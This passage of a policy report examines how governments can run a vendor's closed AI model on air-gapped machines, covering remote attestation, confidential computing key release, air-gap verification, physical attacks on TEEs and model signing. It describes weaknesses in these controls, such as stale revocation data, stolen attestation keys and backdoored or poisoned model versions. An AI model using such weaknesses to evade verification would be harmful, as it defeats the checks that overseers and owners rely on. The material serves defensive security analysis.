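| Kernel | a95f | a95f | e83b | e83b |
| Initial ramdisk | 02cd | **6b17** | 9f64 | **18a2** |
| Kernel start-up options | d4f8 | d4f8 | 5ab9 | **c07d** |

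The report contains c07d, the reference value is 5ab9, and the check fails. Nobody changed the start-up options, but their running digest differs because it is computed from the one before. Loading the right files in the wrong order would also change the result. AMD's report contains only the final digest, so it shows that something changed but not what.

The check would miss the edit if the script were on an ordinary disk that the machine opens after starting, because the launch digest does not cover such disks or programs downloaded later. Engineers can extend the chain by having the measured kernel check the disk's hash. A model's weights need a similar check if the machine loads them after start-up.

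Whoever calculates the approved digest needs components that match the installed ones byte for byte. Asad and colleagues point out that a timestamp inside a program is enough to change the digest. A failed check can therefore result from a careless build or from tampering.

### Three roles and two patterns

Other chip makers follow the same general scheme under different names. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, supplies a common vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9334 in January 2023. It is an informational document, not a formal standard, and it defines roles and messages without prescribing a protocol.

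The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges this evidence against reference values and a set of rules. The relying party acts on the result, for instance by sending secret data or refusing a connection. One organisation can fill several roles, and the vendor and the customer can each be the relying party, depending on who has data or a model to protect. The vendor's position closely resembles one of the RFC's examples, in which a manufacturer puts a machine-learning model on devices it sells and wants to stop buyers from inspecting the model. The manufacturer releases the model, or the key to it, only after the device passes verification. A customer becomes the relying party when it sends secret prompts to machines that someone else runs.

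The RFC describes two patterns for passing evidence. In the background-check pattern, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to a verifier and gets back a result, much as an employer contacts an applicant's former employers. In the passport pattern, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier and receives a signed result, which it can show to any relying party that trusts the verifier.

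Cohere uses both patterns for a hosted service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a proxy, a program on the customer's side that all requests pass through. If the service runs on AMD processors, the proxy does a background check. It sends a nonce, receives the raw evidence and a public encryption key, and encrypts the customer's prompts only after the evidence has passed. The proxy is both verifier and relying party here, which the RFC allows. If the service runs on Intel processors, the machine gets its passport from Intel Trust Authority, an online service. The passport is a signed token that expires within minutes. The proxy checks Intel's signature and which set of rules the machine satisfied. In both cases, the proxy refuses to connect if the check fails.

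Cohere argues that customers can check for themselves what is running, because it publishes the source code of the attested software and lets anyone rebuild it and compare the hashes. That is an advantage over a closed system, but Cohere also supplies the proxy, so a suspicious customer would need to examine that program too.

The choice of pattern affects how much a government reveals. Evidence can include exact firmware versions, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that knowing a machine runs a weak version helps an attacker. A background check may expose this evidence to the relying party, whereas a passport can contain as little as a yes or no. A government that had to prove something about its machines to a vendor would probably prefer the passport, but the vendor would then have to trust whoever issued it.

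### Why the CPU and GPU need a joint check

A CPU report covers only part of a machine that runs a large model. Most of the arithmetic happens on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and firmware. A vendor that checked only the CPU might send its weights to a GPU with debugging switched on. If it checked only the GPU, it would not know what software was passing prompts to the model and collecting the answers. Intel's documentation (2026) states that a GPU is not a complete trusted execution environment by itself and depends on the protected virtual machine on the CPU.

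The GPU produces its own signed report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent study of NVIDIA's design, describes 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or configuration. The verifier identifies the GPU's driver and firmware versions, fetches NVIDIA's signed reference values for them, and compares each record with its reference value. If any record doesn't match, the GPU fails the check.

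A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report could still come from different machines. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* reduces this risk by having the verifier issue one nonce for the CPU, the GPU and the software in the virtual machine. The shared nonce shows that all the evidence was produced for the same request, but not that the chips work together. The virtual machine links them by setting up an encrypted channel with the GPU. The CPU report has already identified the software at the virtual machine's end of the channel, so the verifier can rely on that software to accept only a GPU that has passed verification. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads across many servers, therefore bases trust on the CPU and adds the GPU's evidence to a combined report for each server.

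A joint check can also prevent a machine that fails it from running the model in protected mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the GPU withholds the keys for the encrypted channel until the whole chain of evidence has passed.

The drawback is that verification depends on two chip makers. Intel's service checks the CPU evidence itself but forwards the evidence for up to eight GPUs at a time to NVIDIA's service. If NVIDIA's service does not respond, Intel issues no token, even if nothing is wrong with the machine.

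### Attestation behind an air gap

An air-gapped machine cannot reach either company. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* lists three online services that an ordinary GPU check uses. One supplies reference values, another makes the comparison, and a third confirms that the certificates behind the reference values are still valid. NVIDIA also offers a local verifier, but according to *Attestation using Local Verifier*, only the comparison happens locally, and the reference values and certificate checks still come from NVIDIA's cloud. Staff at an air-gapped site therefore have to carry in copies of everything the verifier needs.

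| What staff carry in | Usual source | Effect of an outdated copy |
|---|---|---|
| CPU certificates | AMD's or Intel's online services | The verifier cannot confirm reports signed under newer firmware |
| GPU reference values | NVIDIA | A legitimate new driver fails |
| Revocation data | The chip makers | A revoked certificate still passes |
| Digests of the approved software | Whoever builds it, often the vendor | A legitimate new version fails |

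Outdated revocation data is the most worrying because it can let a compromised chip pass undetected. Other outdated copies mostly cause false alarms, which staff will notice. The parties therefore have to agree how old the revocation data may be. If staff bring in a new list once a month, a revoked key could go on passing for a month. Chip makers do not always help with this decision. For example, according to notes on an IETF wiki, NVIDIA's download service for reference values does not specify how long a user may keep a copy.

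Fetching the CPU certificates also gives AMD details of the facility's processors. AMD's service looks up each certificate by the chip's identification number and firmware version, so someone on the connected side has to submit both for every processor. A defence ministry may not want to give a foreign chip maker such an inventory of a secret site. AMD has an alternative that omits the identification number, but it is for cloud companies that have enrolled with AMD.

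Some products support attestation on isolated networks. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which stores reference values and revocation data on the customer's premises, though customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. Fortanix, which sells attestation and key-management software, says its product can verify machines offline. Shaik (2026), in *Fortanix Confidential AI for Air-Gapped Defense AI*, says that everything involved stays inside the classified network. That may be true of each check, but someone still has to bring in new revocation data, because an isolated network cannot download it.

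Keeping the copies on site weakens one protection. NVIDIA normally stores reference values outside the customer's systems so that an intruder in those systems cannot reach them. An intruder who reaches the local copy still cannot alter a value without invalidating NVIDIA's signature. But an intruder, or the customer's own staff, could keep using an old set after NVIDIA has replaced it.

Clocks also cause problems. A verifier can use a nonce to confirm that a report is recent without trusting the attester's clock, which is useful because, as Birkholz and colleagues note, many trusted execution environments have no reliable clock of their own. Checking an expiry date, however, requires a clock. In a sample result that Intel publishes, the certificates behind the GPU reference values expire in October and December 2027, so a few minutes of drift would hardly matter. The same drift could make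 a verifier reject a valid token that lasts only minutes, or accept an expired one. On a closed network, the customer also sets the clock, so a vendor that relies on expiry dates has to trust the customer to set it correctly.

The vendor receives a report only if the customer releases it. If the machine is air-gapped, someone can carry a nonce in on a disk and bring the signed report out the same way. If this takes a week, the vendor learns that the machine signed the report at some point during that week, but not whether it was running the approved software the day before or the day after. A customer may also refuse to release reports because they describe its hardware, and the vendor can't distinguish that refusal from an attempt to hide a change. The vendor can instead set rules in advance for a key-release service on the customer's site, which gives the machine the key to the model only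 if its report meets them.

### Who runs the verifier

Whoever writes the verifier's rules decides which software counts as approved. If the customer controlled the only verifier, the customer could approve a version without the usage monitor, and every later check would pass. If the vendor controlled it, the vendor could stop approving the customer's machines, which would be close to the remote switch that the Department of War feared. The vendor would also receive details of the customer's hardware.

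Each side therefore has reason to want its own verifier, and RFC 9334 allows this, since one machine can produce evidence for several relying parties. The parties can also split control of the rules. In NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the vendor sets the conditions for releasing the key to its model, while the customer sets the rules for infrastructure and availability. Fortanix supplies the software that applies them, either as an online service or on the customer's premises. This arrangement is sensible, but it protects the vendor only if the customer cannot secretly change the vendor's rules.

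The vendor's verifier may run on a machine that the customer controls. Birkholz and colleagues suggest having a verifier attest to its own software before anyone accepts its results. Intel offers a version of this for its online service. According to Cohere, a customer can submit a token and receive proof that every part of the service that issued it was running unmodified code in protected Intel hardware. This would expose a rogue employee or an intruder at Intel, but it would not reassure a customer who distrusts Intel itself, because the proof depends on Intel's own chips.

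Separate verifiers also share a weakness if they accept the same chip maker's root key. Asad and colleagues report that researchers extracted the secret behind the signing keys from AMD's first generation of chips with this technology, using software alone. With that secret, an attacker could forge reports for any firmware version. A patch has since closed the first flaw that the researchers used. But NVIDIA's reference design still lists that generation, code-named Milan, among its supported processors. A vendor worried about its customer, or a customer worried about a contractor, would do better to require newer chips. (Physical attacks are a separate problem, which comes up under confidential computing.)

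### What a pass leaves open

Attestation identifies the software a machine started but doesn't show whether that software is secure. If the approved version has a security hole, or someone hid a backdoor in it before approval, the hashes will still match. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) defines a trusted computer as one that aims to guarantee that a program does what it is told, and adds that the program must be "correctly constructed". Someone has to check the program's construction separately.

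The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that develops hardware-security standards, argues in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something real, such as an audit. It adds that an unexplained hash is worthless if a state forces a cloud provider to install a compromised version. Publishing the software in a public log makes a secret substitution harder, though nobody may ever read what is published. A customer can at least ask for the source code of ordinary software and have experts review it, but model weights offer nothing comparable to read.

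A pass is also weaker evidence of the machine's current state than of how it started. Asad and colleagues note that AMD's launch digest records only how the virtual machine started, so a new report will contain the same digest even if someone has broken into the software since. Cohere says that its repeated checks reflect the machine's current state instead of its state on the day of installation, but the nonce shows only that the machine is answering now. Frequent restarts would shorten the period in doubt but interrupt the service.

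Attestation does not record what anyone did with the model, which is its biggest gap for a vendor worried about misuse. The same approved software can summarise supply reports or citizens' private messages, and the attestation would be identical. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses, as a subject for research, hardware that could produce verifiable reports of how people have used AI chips, including where they have deployed models, without exposing secrets. Attestation can still help indirectly, because if the approved software includes a monitor or a log, the vendor can confirm that the machine started it.

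A failed check also needs interpretation. The Trusted Computing Group says that bugs can cause checks to fail and lead to hardware worth millions being wrongly rejected, and that the industry has not yet reached the point where nearly all failures reflect real problems. If a driver update reaches the machine before the verifier has the matching reference values, the resulting failure could look like cheating to parties that already distrust each other. The vendor and the government would do well to agree beforehand on how to investigate a failure and how long the service may keep running during the investigation.

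Finally, a report covers only the machine that produced it. Someone could run copied weights on a second server without ever requesting a report from it. The chip maker's certificate shows that a chip is genuine, but not that it belongs to the agreed set of machines. A verifier can reject chips that are not on an agreed list, but finding out whether other machines are running the model would take evidence other than the reports.

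## Confidential computing: running a vendor's encrypted model on the customer's machines

A vendor can use an attestation report to check what software a government's machine started, but the report alone doesn't stop the government from running something else. With confidential computing, the vendor delivers the model's weights encrypted, and a machine gets the decryption key only after it passes attestation.

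The weights still have to be decrypted on the customer's premises, because a processor needs the actual numbers to calculate an answer. Methods of calculating on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judges them too immature for AI inference. (Pattern Labs, an AI security company, is now called Irregular.) The trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to hide the decrypted weights even from the machine's operating system. It also disables the debugging tools engineers normally use to watch a program run.

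In 2026 NVIDIA published two reference architectures, or blueprints, for running closed models this way. The first packages the vendor's software as a complete virtual machine. The second uses containers, which are smaller packages that a program called Kubernetes can distribute across many servers.

### How the key reaches the model

The vendor starts by building a guest image, a file containing the operating system and the programs that will load and run the model. It records the image's hashes, signs it, and encrypts the weights. Vendors commonly use two keys for this:

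encrypted weights = encrypt (weights, data key)

wrapped key = encrypt (data key, master key)

The vendor can send the wrapped key with the weights, while the master key stays in a key service, which stores keys and uses them under fixed rules. In NVIDIA's virtual-machine design, the vendor loads its keys into a key service on the customer's site, along with a policy specifying which software and hardware may receive them.

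Staff can then carry the encrypted weights across the air gap on ordinary disks. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief who stole a disk could keep the encrypted files for years, until someone breaks into the key service or finds a way to break the encryption.

On the site, the customer's technicians set up the firmware, switch the GPUs into confidential mode and start a virtual machine from the vendor's image. At this point, it has no key and cannot read the model. The rest of the sequence is automatic:

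1. The virtual machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and includes the public key in its attestation evidence.
2. The key service checks the result of the attestation and the identity of the requester. If both satisfy the vendor's policy, it unwraps the data key.
3. The service encrypts the data key with the temporary public key, so that only the virtual machine can read it, and sends it back.
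4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, passes them to the GPUs through an encrypted channel, and begins to accept requests.

According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, every component that handles readable weights, prompts, answers or intermediate results has to be inside the attested boundary. The system encrypts the CPU's memory and the connections between chips, but not the GPU's own memory. Data stays readable there because the design treats the whole GPU package as safe, according to *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026).

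For the vendor, the main gain is that a virtual machine won't get the key to the model if its approved software has been changed. If an administrator removes a usage monitor from the image, the machine may still start, but it can't decrypt the weights. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* describes how the parties can test this with a harmless sample key before any real weights arrive. An approved machine should receive the key, but a machine with altered software, a wrongly configured GPU or expired certificates should not. The vendor still has to put the monitor in the image, and NVIDIA leaves guardrails, training and fine-tuning out of the scope of its design.

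### What each side can verify and what stays hidden

The table follows the division of roles in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*. A government may fill both middle roles itself or hire a contractor to operate the machines.

| Party | What it can verify | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | That the key service released keys only to approved software, if it receives the service's records | Prompts, answers and the customer's operational logs |
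| Customer, as owner of the data | Which approved image is running, and what traffic enters and leaves it | Weights and model keys |
| Operator of the machines | Health, load, failures and attestation results | Weights, keys and the contents of protected memory |
| Operator of the key service | The evidence behind each request, and whether the service released the key | Prompts and answers |

NVIDIA also lists what the design doesn't protect against, including flaws in the vendor's inference software, an application that records prompts, a compromised administrator of the key service, and side channels (indirect leaks, for instance through the timing of a calculation). For a government, the most important entry is a malicious guest image from the vendor. The customer would be entering state secrets into software that it did not write and, under the profile in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated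 Configuration Profile Template*, cannot log into.

NVIDIA differs from Pattern Labs and Anthropic on how much of that software the customer should see. In NVIDIA's design, the image is encrypted and the vendor keeps exclusive control of its source code. NVIDIA argues that the parties can usually agree on signed files, measured builds and network rules without unrestricted access to each other's code, but accepts that high-security customers may want a source review or an outside audit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the image's contents are normally not secret from anyone, and that all parties must be able to audit the source code.

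Pattern Labs argues that the program inside the TEE should be a general loader. The model's weights and architecture reach it as encrypted data, so the program doesn't need to contain the vendor's secrets. A vendor might fairly object that its inference code also has commercial value, since the speed of a service depends on it. But a government with classified prompts has good reason to insist on this approach, because it cannot otherwise tell a careful loader from one that copies its data.

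Reading the source code is not quite enough, because whoever compiles the program could add something that the published source lacks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore warn against letting one party control the build. They prefer a reproducible build, which each party can repeat to check that the results match, as Cohere's customers can. If that is impossible, specialists can compare the finished program with its source, or the parties can use an image that an independent group has built and checked.

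An air gap reduces the harm that a bad software image could do, because the image would have no connection over which to send stolen prompts. Prompts are more likely to leak through the logs. According to NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, the vendor decides which events the software reports, and the machine's operator decides whether to collect them. NVIDIA recommends leaving prompts and answers out of the logs by default. A customer that sends logs to the vendor for support would still want to read them first.

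### What the customer gives up

A government that holds readable weights can examine them with any method it likes. If it holds only encrypted weights, it can still question the model and study the answers, but tools for examining the weights or the model's internal calculations have to run inside the TEE, as part of an image the vendor has approved.

Such tools can work there. Tinfoil, the company for which Verma and Drean wrote their study, has run one, vLLM-lens, in confidential mode with an organisation named Pour Demain. The tool had to send instructions to the GPU by a slower method, which added 25 to 35 percentage points to the delay in Tinfoil's tests of ordinary inference. An inspector who is not in a hurry could accept that. Getting the vendor's consent is harder, because a customer looking for something the vendor has hidden would have to tell the vendor in advance how it planned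 to look.

The customer also can't adapt the model freely, as agencies can with NVIDIA's open Nemotron models. To train a closed model further in NVIDIA's confidential design, the customer would need a separate arrangement with the vendor.

### Control of the key as a means of shutdown

Unlike Anthropic at the Department of War, a vendor that controls the key service for an encrypted model can switch the model off, although with a delay. In one of NVIDIA's acceptance tests, the vendor disables the key, and the expected result is that decryption fails during start-up and the service does not run. Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so a model already in memory would presumably keep running until something interrupted it.

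Interruptions are routine because servers need rebooting, GPUs need resetting, and software crashes. Technicians also cannot move a running model to a second machine while they repair the first. NVIDIA confirmed in a thread on its developer forum, *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, that its confidential mode does not currently support such a move, since a dishonest owner could use it to transfer the contents to a machine it controls. Any maintenance that stops the virtual machine therefore leads to another request for the key, and so does adding a server.

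A security update can unintentionally have the same effect. If the customer patches a component that attestation measures, the old policy no longer matches and the key service won't release the keys. NVIDIA allows for emergency access to restore a failed service, but this access doesn't include the keys. If the repair changes a measured component, the model stays locked until someone reviews, approves and registers the new measurement, so during a military operation the vendor's speed could matter as much as its willingness to help.

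If a foreign customer's copy of the model needed a key from a service in the United States, an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could stop the model at its next restart, even behind an air gap.

The vendor's power to withdraw keys also has a security purpose, so a customer has reason not to demand that the vendor give it up entirely. Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in an image that the vendor approved last year. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can use the old image to get at the model as long as the key service still accepts it, so the vendor must withdraw its approval. Withdrawing approval of one faulty version is the same technical act as withdrawing approval of every version. The parties can limit by contract when the vendor may withdraw approval, but the key service can't verify that the vendor has a good reason.

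### Where the keys are kept

The vendor's leverage depends largely on where the key service runs and who can change its rules. The table compares four arrangements for an air-gapped site.

| Who keeps the keys | Can the customer restart without the vendor? | Can the vendor refuse? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor, on its own premises | No; someone must carry each exchange across the gap | Yes, at every start | The customer depends on the vendor's consent and on communications |
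| Local service under the vendor's policy | Yes, for approved software on approved machines | For anything new; for existing approvals, only if a policy change reaches the service | Someone on site might alter the policy or break into the service |
| Customer, under its own policy | Yes | No | The customer can decrypt the weights |
| A key service inside the TEE | Yes, as long as that service survives | When someone has to load the key again | Difficult to build, and some TEEs cannot store a key through a power cut |

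Keeping the keys with the vendor gives the weights the best legal and physical protection, because the customer never has custody of the master key. However, this arrangement is poorly suited to an isolated network, and the vendor must also protect its own key service. Many vendors would use a cloud company's ready-made service, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an intruder with the right cloud account could edit a policy to grant themselves access. A vendor that builds its own service avoids this risk but must check attestation evidence correctly, which the two companies call a challenging engineering task.

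Letting the customer control the key service removes the threat of a shutdown, but also most of the vendor's protection. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, if anyone except the model's owner runs the key service and only software rules protect it, the guarantee breaks because the host could decrypt the weights. Encryption would still help against outside thieves, so the arrangement may suit a vendor that trusts the government but not its contractors.

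The local service in NVIDIA's design is a compromise between these two because it applies the vendor's policy in the customer's building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's objection also applies here, but with less force if the keys are in a hardware security module, a device built to use keys without revealing them. NVIDIA also tries to separate the people involved by giving whoever runs the key service no administrative access to the servers by default. On a government site, however, the people who run the key service and those who administer the servers may answer to the same minister. The vendor could ask a third party to take custody of the keys, which raises questions of escrow law and practice.

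If the key service runs inside the TEE, the key never leaves protected memory. RAND, an American think tank, effectively requires this for the top two of its five security levels for model weights, the two intended to withstand state-backed thieves. But some TEEs have no permanent storage of their own, so the service must stay running to retain the key, and after a power failure the site might have to ask the vendor for it again.

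Whichever arrangement they choose, the parties can keep the key service disconnected except when a machine needs to start. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest this for especially risky models because it gives an attacker fewer chances to request a key. But if a server crashes at night, the customer can't restart the model on it until someone is available to reconnect the service. An ordinary breakdown of the key service also prevents a restart, since NVIDIA's design keeps the model locked if the service doesn't respond.

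### How much speed confidential mode costs

Confidential mode can reduce a machine's output by almost nothing or by half, depending mainly on the software. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* compares the performance of a large open model, Qwen 3.5, on the company's B300 chips with the protection on and off. Turning it on reduced throughput, the number of tokens (word fragments) produced per second, by between 1.0 and 7.5 per cent across 14 combinations of load and prompt length. The average loss was just under 4 per cent. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance, but only two of the 14 combinations reached that level. NVIDIA also measured the wait for the first token but did not include the results in its table.

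Verma and Drean tested a wider range of software, also on B300 chips and on the older H200. They work for a company that sells confidential inference and would benefit from reporting small slowdowns, so the large ones they published are fairly credible, even though most come from a single run in each mode. In their best result, which used software that NVIDIA had adapted for confidential mode, each token took about 1 per cent longer. The slowdown was far greater with popular software that lacked those adaptations.

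| Test | Software | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 4 to 256 requests at once (NVIDIA) | Adapted | 1.0–7.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s, one short request (Verma and Drean) | Not adapted | 48% |
| Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s, 32 long requests (Verma and Drean) | Not adapted | 30% |
| Training all the weights of Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s (Verma and Drean) | Standard training software | 21.0% |
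| Training a small add-on to the same model (Verma and Drean) | Standard training software | 29.7% |

In confidential mode, the arithmetic inside the GPU still runs at full speed. Communication is slower because the system has to encrypt everything that passes between the CPU and a GPU and copy it through a staging area. On a B300, sending one instruction to the GPU took 7.4 microseconds normally and 26 in confidential mode. If a step needs 1,000 separate instructions, the difference adds up to almost 19 milliseconds. Adapted software avoids most of this delay by recording a sequence of instructions once and replaying it with a single command, and by letting the CPU prepare the next step while it waits for the previous result.

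Since the extra time per step is roughly fixed, it matters less when each step does more work. A busy public service spreads the extra time over many requests handled together, but a classified system with a handful of analysts may process one request at a time, which is the worst case in the measurements. The customer can't install better software because the vendor builds the image, so it would be sensible for the customer to measure the speed during acceptance testing and put a minimum speed in the contract.

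Restarts also take longer, though the delay matters little for a model that restarts once a month. The fastest ordinary method of copying data to the GPU ran at 55.7 gigabytes per second without protection, and the best method in confidential mode ran at 15.0. At those rates, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 18 seconds without protection and 67 seconds in confidential mode, not counting the time to read and decrypt the files.

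### How many GPUs it can cover

Confidential computing can span several GPUs, which most frontier models need because they are too large for one. NVIDIA gives the limit as eight GPUs, with encryption on the links between them, for both the Blackwell B200 and the newer B300. Verma and Drean's tests on eight B300s confirm that this works in practice. Some papers from 2026 say that confidential computing cannot span several GPUs, but this is out of date, although it was once true of some products. NVIDIA's release notes for an earlier version of its software listed support for the B200 with one GPU per confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200 for single-GPU and multi-GPU use.

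The older Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, can also work in groups, but only in a separate mode called Protected PCIe. Verma and Drean report that the links between the GPUs carry unencrypted data in this mode. Blackwell is the better choice for a vendor worried about someone with access to the inside of the server. Its better protection reduces speed somewhat, because its design treats the switch that connects the GPUs as untrusted, so the switch can't do part of their arithmetic, as it does on Hopper.

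There is less evidence for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a product page, advertises protection across all 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack but gives no measurements. The container blueprint's list of supported platforms doesn't yet include Rubin. Eight GPUs is therefore the largest group for which both NVIDIA's technical documentation and outside tests support the claim of protection.

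Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), on one server with eight GPUs. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models at a few trillion parameters, and at one byte per parameter, such models could exceed a single server's GPU memory. NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions* says that its virtual-machine design does not solve expanding across servers, and that operators would have to build their own tools for it. The container design is better suited to running many copies of a model.

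NVIDIA also requires every GPU in a server to be in confidential mode, and a model that uses several GPUs must use all of them. So a ministry with an eight-GPU server couldn't give four GPUs to the vendor's protected model and use the other four for ordinary work.

### Why physical possession is the hard case

Cloud companies developed confidential computing largely to reassure customers who keep data on their servers. A cloud operator caught opening its servers to steal from customers would lose its business. By contrast, a government that runs a vendor's model on its own site owns the machine, keeps it for years, decides who enters the room, and may have an intelligence service with its own hardware laboratory.

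NVIDIA treats most physical attacks as out of scope and recommends keeping the servers in a physically secure data centre. This helps against burglars and foreign spies, but it doesn't protect the vendor from the customer, who employs the guards. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims to ensure that attacks by a machine's owner are not "economically or logically viable". But weights that cost billions to develop might justify an expensive attack, and a state doesn't need to profit from it.

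University researchers showed in autumn 2025 that such attacks need not be expensive. They published three findings, all of which require physical access to the server:

- *Battering RAM*, from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, defeated protections in Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The equipment cost about $50.
- *WireTap*, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted an attestation key from an Intel SGX server, also with DDR4 memory, for less than $1,000.
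- *TEE.fail*, by a group from the same two American universities, extended the problem to current servers with DDR5 memory. It affected Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and the researchers showed that stolen attestation keys could also undermine the protection of NVIDIA's GPUs.

Consistent with their earlier statements, Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks fall outside the threats these products are meant to resist, and AMD said it planned no mitigation for *TEE.fail*. Vendors that follow NVIDIA's blueprints are still exposed, because the blueprints rely on Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine look protected, and the key service would then release the model's key to it. RAND's standard for the most dangerous models requires a TEE that resists physical attack, and on this evidence the current processors do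 not meet it.

Confidential computing is still worth having on a government site because a bribed administrator, a careless contractor or a foreign hacker who has got into the network would find the weights encrypted. Even the government would have to tamper with its own servers deliberately, which is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding than copying a readable file. How much that matters to the vendor depends on whether anyone would discover the tampering. Writing about checks between rival states, Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors do with sealed equipment. Today's TEEs don't make tampering evident by themselves, so someone would have to inspect the machine.

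### Trust in the chip makers

Both parties also have to trust companies that neither of them controls. NVIDIA gives each GPU its private signing key during manufacturing, and Intel or AMD supplies the processor that holds the protected virtual machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list a hidden flaw planted at a supplier among the risks that the rest of the design cannot remove. A government or a vendor can commission experts to look for such a flaw, but much of the relevant firmware is closed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* concludes that NVIDIA's proprietary components still hinder security analysis. Verma and Drean, whose company runs these chips daily, could trace several delays only as far as closed firmware and had to leave the explanation to NVIDIA.

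For an American agency, all three chip makers are at least domestic companies under American law. A European or Asian government has to rely on another country's companies, and possibly that country's government, for every proof its machines produce. Confidential computing thus protects an American vendor against a foreign customer better than it protects that customer against the US government. If the United States restricted support, existing servers would not stop at once, but the customer could lose access to new chips, certificates and security fixes, and a vendor might then reject the outdated machines under its policy. Ansari notes that controls built into hardware are feasible only because chip manufacturing is concentrated, and expects this to last only for a limited time. Until then, a customer that rejects these suppliers has few alternatives.

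Security experts nevertheless rate the technology highly. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), 14 workshop participants from industry, government and civil society scored possible improvements to AI security, and seven other experts judged how difficult each would be. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which accounts for difficulty and how much others are already doing. Irregular, which sells security services, helped design the study. Its disclosure of commercial interests mentions red-teaming, audits, partnerships and standards, but not confidential computing.

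The participants were ranking protections for AI in general, and protecting a model is harder than usual at a government site where the customer owns the hardware. A tamper-proof module for weights, meaning dedicated hardware that would resist theft or misuse, ranked eighth on the same list. Its separate listing suggests that the experts did not expect today's TEEs to be enough, though the module did not make the top ten for cost-effectiveness.

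## Confirming that the running model is the approved one

Attestation and encrypted delivery both compare a machine's software with a list of approved hashes, so someone has to draw up that list and keep it current. If the customer can see the model's files, this mostly takes careful record-keeping. A customer who can see only the model's answers has to rely on statistics, recalculation or cryptographic proofs.

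### Signing the files

A large model arrives as a directory of many files. To sign it, the vendor's software hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with the vendor's private key. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of free tools for signing models this way. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) say in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the tools handle models of any format and size. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, says NVIDIA is adopting the standard for its model catalogue.

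The vendor can choose among several kinds of key. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the signer logs in with an online identity and the service records the signature in a public log. In the example in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the verifier has to name the expected signer, because a valid signature from anyone else doesn't show that the model is genuine. A vendor might not want a public log to show that it has made a model for an intelligence service. The tools also accept certificates and ordinary key pairs, which suit an isolated network better. Staff bring the vendor's public key onto the network once and use it to check every later delivery. They should confirm the key by a separate route, since anyone who replaced it with their own could sign models that would pass the check.

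When a model arrives, staff verify the signature before the files enter the network, then store the hashes as reference values. The program that loads the model should hash the files again each time, because someone may have altered them on disk since they arrived. At two gigabytes per second, hashing a terabyte takes a little over eight minutes, or less if several processor cores share the work. If the hardware attests this program along with the other software, the attestation report indirectly covers the weights too.

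A signature stays valid after the vendor finds a fault in the model, so the flawed version will still pass a signature check. The site therefore needs a current list of approved versions as well as the vendor's key.

Build provenance adds a record of how a file was made. The best-known standard, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), calls for a statement of what went into a build and which system ran it. At the stricter levels, the build system signs the statement, so a single developer cannot easily forge it. Google (2023) recommended SLSA and Sigstore to model makers to protect against tampering and poisoned data. For a model, the statement could list the training code and the hashes of the datasets. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also aims for tamper-proof records about models.

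Provenance would help a government detect whether an intruder had changed a model between training and delivery. It would do much less to address the fear in the Anthropic case, that the vendor itself might poison a new version, because the vendor runs the build system. With ordinary software, a suspicious customer can rebuild the program and compare hashes. Rebuilding a frontier model would mean repeating its training at enormous cost, and small numerical differences between runs would almost certainly produce a different hash.

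### What the approved bundle has to include

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that systematically kept Claude from choosing the most likely next token. Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and made obvious syntax errors in code, and the bug went undetected for weeks. Checking the weights could not have caught it, because the fault was in the software that ran the model. The paper also cites an evaluation of companies that host the open model Kimi K2, which found that the model's tool use at some of them was only 61 to 72 per cent similar to that of a reference version.

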